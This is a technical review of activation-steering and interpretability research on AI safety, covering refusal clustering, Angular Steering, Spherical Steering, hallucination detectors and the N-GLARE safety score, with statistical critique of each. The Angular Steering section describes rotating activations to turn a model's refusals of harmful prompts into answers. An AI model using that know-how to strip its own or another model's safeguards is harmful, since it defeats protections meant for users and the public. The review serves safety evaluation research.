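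A fairer test would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, like those in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, so that topic, template and length are similar. The researcher could then calculate the average squared distance of unit-length activations from their mean for each class, compare the two averages, and resample whole pairs to get error bars.

Even in matched pairs, harmful prompts might cluster more tightly because the model, just before it answers, is preparing much the same refusal to all of them but a different answer to each harmless prompt. If that is the cause, the difference in clustering should shrink in a version of the model whose refusal behaviour has been removed.

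## Do rotations and turning angles reveal anything about safety?

Rotating a model's activations can change how often it refuses and how it answers factual questions, but these experiments don't show that refusal or truthfulness is arranged in a circle. So far, the angle by which activations turn from one layer or message to the next is a weak or poorly tested sign of safety. Most angles in this research aren't circular data, so circular statistics rarely applies.

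### Which angles are circular data?

The angle between two vectors runs from 0° to 180° and doesn't wrap around, so an ordinary average works. In thousands of dimensions, these angles also cluster around 90°. LatentBiopsy uses this kind of angle, which isn't circular even when plotted on a ring.

An activation's two coordinates in a plane give an angle from 0° to 360°. This angle is circular, since 359° is next to 1°, so R̄ and the Rayleigh test apply, but the result depends on the plane. If the plane comes from principal components, reversing the arbitrary sign of one reflects all the angles together and leaves R̄ unchanged. Whitening the activations or moving the origin changes R̄. If an activation lies close to the plane's origin, its angle is mostly noise.

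### The days of the week

The clearest circular feature in language models is the day of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B's activations for the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon. The words "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously.

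Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The model's later activations barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Moving an activation along the ring hardly affected the hour that the model predicted. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the activations gathered around the seven days, with none in between.

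Even for days of the week, seven categories describe the data better than a continuous angle does. The mean resultant length, R̄, would be a poor summary because the directions of evenly spaced days cancel out.

Gupta and colleagues also list months, modular arithmetic and a helix for numbers among the known circular structures. None concerns safety, and no safety-relevant circular feature appears to have been published by early December 2026. This isn't surprising, because days of the week repeat, while increasingly firm refusal has no obvious way of leading back to compliance.

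### Refusal around a circle

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) measured refusal at different angles in a plane containing a refusal direction and a principal component of the refusal directions from different layers. They rotated the part of each activation in this plane to a chosen angle, keeping its length and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded the behaviour of six models on 104 harmful prompts every 10° around the circle. In the main tests, they rotated only activations that already pointed towards refusal.

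All six models had an arc with frequent refusals and an opposite arc with few. In five of them, refusals gave way first to tactful redirection and then to direct or indirect answers. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B.

A single refusal direction would produce the same pattern. If the in-plane part has length ρ and its angle from the refusal direction is θ, its component along that direction is ρ cos θ. This is largest at 0° and smallest at 180°. To find out whether the plane's other axis matters, a researcher could fit

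refusal rate = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

Here b measures the effect of the refusal direction, and c measures the effect of the other axis. If c is near zero, angles such as 60° and 300° have the same effect, and the plane adds little beyond a single direction. Adding terms in cos 2θ and sin 2θ would detect effects that are the same at opposite angles, such as general damage to the model. This is a proper use of circular statistics, although the researcher chooses the angle rather than observing it.

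The average refusal curve could also look smooth if each of the 104 prompts switched abruptly at its own angle. Separate curves for each prompt, with repeated sampling at each angle, would show whether refusal changes abruptly or gradually for individual prompts.

As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect in five of the six models. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average only 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The rotated part is therefore about 2% as long as the activation, and rotating it changes the activation very little, whatever the plane represents. A fairer control would move activations as far as the original rotation did, but in an unrelated direction.

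Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that they chose the plane heuristically and that it may not suit other behaviours or models. In Qwen2.5-3B, scores on general benchmarks dropped at about a third of the rotation angles. They attribute the drop to other features in the same plane.

### Does the pattern hold for sycophancy?

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tested Angular Steering as a baseline on three models and three datasets. The rank correlation between the steering angle and the model's behaviour averaged −0.29, and they concluded that the angle had no consistent effect.

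Rank correlation is a poor measure if the angles span the full circle. A perfect cosine curve falls from 0° to 180° and rises again to 360°, so its rank correlation with the angle is zero. But this can't explain why the angle had almost no effect in Llama, or why opposite angles had similar effects in Gemma, when a single direction would produce opposite effects. Averaged over the nine combinations, the method's largest reduction in sycophancy was 2 percentage points and its largest increase was 13, so it may mostly have disturbed the models.

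*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) limits its comparison of steering methods to angles from 0° to 180°, because two angles on the full circle can share a cosine. This puts rotation on the same scale as methods that set a target cosine, but the comparison can't show whether the two sides of the circle differ.

### Rotating towards truthful answers

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the whole activation instead of only its component in a fixed plane. It defines an axis from −μ ("hallucinated") to μ ("truthful"), where μ is the difference-in-means direction between true and false answers.

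To steer an activation, they scale it to a unit vector u, measure its angle θ to μ, and move it a fraction t of the way along the shortest path on the sphere:

u′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) u + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ

They then restore the original length. For example, with θ = 100° and t = 0.3, the new angle is 70°. Activations usually lie near 90° from any given direction, so t = 0.5 moves most of them to about 45°, a drastic change.

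The table gives their results on TruthfulQA, in percent. The multiple-choice score averages three measures of how strongly a model prefers true answers to false ones. For free-form answers, one judge model rated truthfulness and another rated informativeness.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice | True | Informative | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
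| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector addition | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Vector addition | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

The multiple-choice gains are large, and the method also beat two other steering methods and a prompt with five examples. The free-answer results are less impressive, as Llama's answers became more informative but no more truthful. The last column multiplies the overall rates of true and informative answers, so it doesn't give the share of answers that were both. For Llama, that share could be anywhere from 49% to 67% with Spherical Steering and from 41% to 59% without steering.

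The effects of stronger rotation suggest that the axis partly represents caution. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, raising the maximum rotation from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the share of true answers from 49% to 97% but reduced the share of informative answers from 97% to 12%. The prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and that reply can count as true.

The method also helped on tasks that have little to do with truthfulness. Llama's accuracy rose from 83% to 95% on 100 questions about plausible causes and effects, and from 75% to 89% on choosing the better ending for a story. The direction may therefore separate good answers from bad ones in a given format, not just true answers from false ones.

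### What the von Mises-Fisher gate does

Spherical Steering has a gate that decides how far to rotate each token's activation. It compares two von Mises-Fisher (vMF) densities with the same κ, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. The difference between the resulting probabilities is

δ = p(hallucinated) − p(truthful) = −tanh(κ μ·u)

If δ is at or below a threshold β, the activation doesn't change. Otherwise the fraction is t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β), where α sets the maximum. The table shows the result for β = 0.3, which You and colleagues used in one test, and κ = 20, their suggested default.

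| Cosine with μ | Angle to μ | δ | Rotation, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° | −0.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 91.1° | 0.38 | 11% |
| −0.05 | 92.9° | 0.76 | 66% |
| −0.10 | 95.7° | 0.96 | 95% |

The gate is a threshold on cosine similarity followed by a steep ramp. You et al. chose κ instead of estimating it from data, as with the Truthfulness Separator Vector, and they acknowledge that κ doesn't change the order in which activations trigger the gate.

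With these settings, the gate opens at a cosine of −0.0155, so close to zero that about one in six random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would open it. An offset shared by all activations could also keep the gate open or shut for nearly every token, so the threshold needs tuning for each layer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, gating kept the quality of free answers stable up to the maximum strength, whereas without the gate it fell sharply once α exceeded 0.6. However, the gate leaves some tokens unrotated, so it rotates activations less overall at the same α. A fairer comparison would match the average rotation and include a plain cosine threshold to test whether the vMF formula adds anything.

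### Is constant length the reason it works?

You et al. attribute their gains over vector addition to keeping the activation's length constant. They found that average lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer, so length carried little information about truth. That doesn't imply that changing the length does harm.

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of changing an activation's direction and changing its length in seven models. Adding a vector and then restoring the original length had nearly the same effects as plain addition. They also rotated every token's activation to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction and varied only its length. Making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores moved by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Keeping the length constant therefore made the text less fluent at high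 strength.

A more likely advantage of rotation is that it controls the angle for each token, whereas adding a fixed vector turns short activations more than long ones. Aparin and Gaintseva got their highest task scores by rotating every token to the same cosine with the concept direction, even at a moderate target cosine of 0.5.

### Turning between layers

Even without steering, an activation changes direction as it passes through the model. HalluShift, a hallucination detector, uses this change in direction as its score. In the version that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations 60% and 85% of the way through the layers. This score performed close to chance on both of their datasets of freely generated answers.

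DRIFT is a probe trained on the full differences between four layers, along with the cosines and the lengths of the differences. Its AUROC was about 0.91 on HaluBench but, like that of every other method, near chance on RAGTruth. Only six of its 49,164 inputs were cosines. A simpler probe on a single layer did equally well on HaluBench, so there is no sign that turning provided the useful information.

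A turning angle depends on the size and direction of a layer's contribution and on the length of the activation it is added to. Two texts can therefore produce the same angle for unrelated reasons.

### N-GLARE

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, use turning angles to rate a whole model's safety without generating any text. Red-teaming, the usual alternative, attacks a model with many prompts and judges its replies. N-GLARE instead runs prepared conversations through the model:

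1. Use four kinds of conversation: benign ones, jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with a fixed refusal as every reply, and harmful requests repeated plainly.
2. Before each reply, record the last token's activation, averaged within the lower, middle and upper layers. The sequence of activations is the conversation's trajectory.
3. Find the main principal components of the benign activations. For each point on a trajectory, compute the residual, which is the part that these components don't explain.
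4. Measure the angle between the residual and the step to the next point. An angle below 90° means that the conversation is moving further from benign activity.
5. Divide each trajectory into stages by distance travelled, and compare the distributions of angles for two kinds of conversation at each stage.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. The separability score, JSS, is the sum of this divergence over the stages, averaged over the three groups of layers. Lin and colleagues call the angles together with their stages an angular-probabilistic trajectory.

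Their final safety score is the average of two ratios. The first is the JSS between jailbreaks and benign conversations divided by the JSS between plain harmful requests and benign conversations. The second is the smallest divergence between jailbreaks and refusals at any stage divided by the largest, so it falls if the two become hard to distinguish at some stage.

These angles run from 0° to 180°, so they aren't circular data and can be shown in ordinary histograms. A baseline of 90° isn't always right, however. If successive activations are unrelated, with equally long residuals and no other variation, each step tends to undo the current residual. The angle is then about 135°, even though the conversation has no trend. Sampling noise also produces some divergence, averaging about 0.1 bits between two samples of 30 angles drawn from the same distribution and sorted into ten bins.

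### Does N-GLARE match red-teaming?

Lin and colleagues compared the score with results from 21 red-teaming protocols and over 7,000 test cases. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report strong agreement across more than 40 models, though it declined mildly as they added models. They also report p-values far below the usual thresholds, but with 40 models even a τ of 0.3 has a p-value below 0.01.

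The appendix, which covers 36 models, shows weaker agreement. For the 35 models with complete figures, the average of the two ratios has a τ of only about 0.1 with the overall red-teaming score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest N-GLARE score, 0.16, but one of the best red-teaming scores, 80 out of 100. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 0.62 on N-GLARE and 59 on red-teaming. Agreement is much stronger among the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, with a τ of about 0.6. Unless the published rankings include an adjustment missing from the appendix, N-GLARE is more useful for comparing related models than for ranking models from different families.

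The ranking also depends on the choice of conversations. When Lin and colleagues changed the jailbreak dataset, the average τ between the resulting rankings was 0.54, so about 23% of model pairs changed order.

In another test, they trained versions of one model to prefer either safe or harmful answers and tracked JSS during training. When they trained for safety, the JSS between jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs. It changed before the rate of unsafe answers in 45% of runs and after it in 48%, so it wasn't a reliable early warning of changes in that rate.

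N-GLARE takes less compute than red-teaming, but the claim that it uses less than 1% of the tokens overstates the savings, because Lin and colleagues count each pass through the model as one token even though the model has to process the whole conversation. The jailbreaks are also prepared in advance, so they can't adapt to the model's replies the way a live attacker can.
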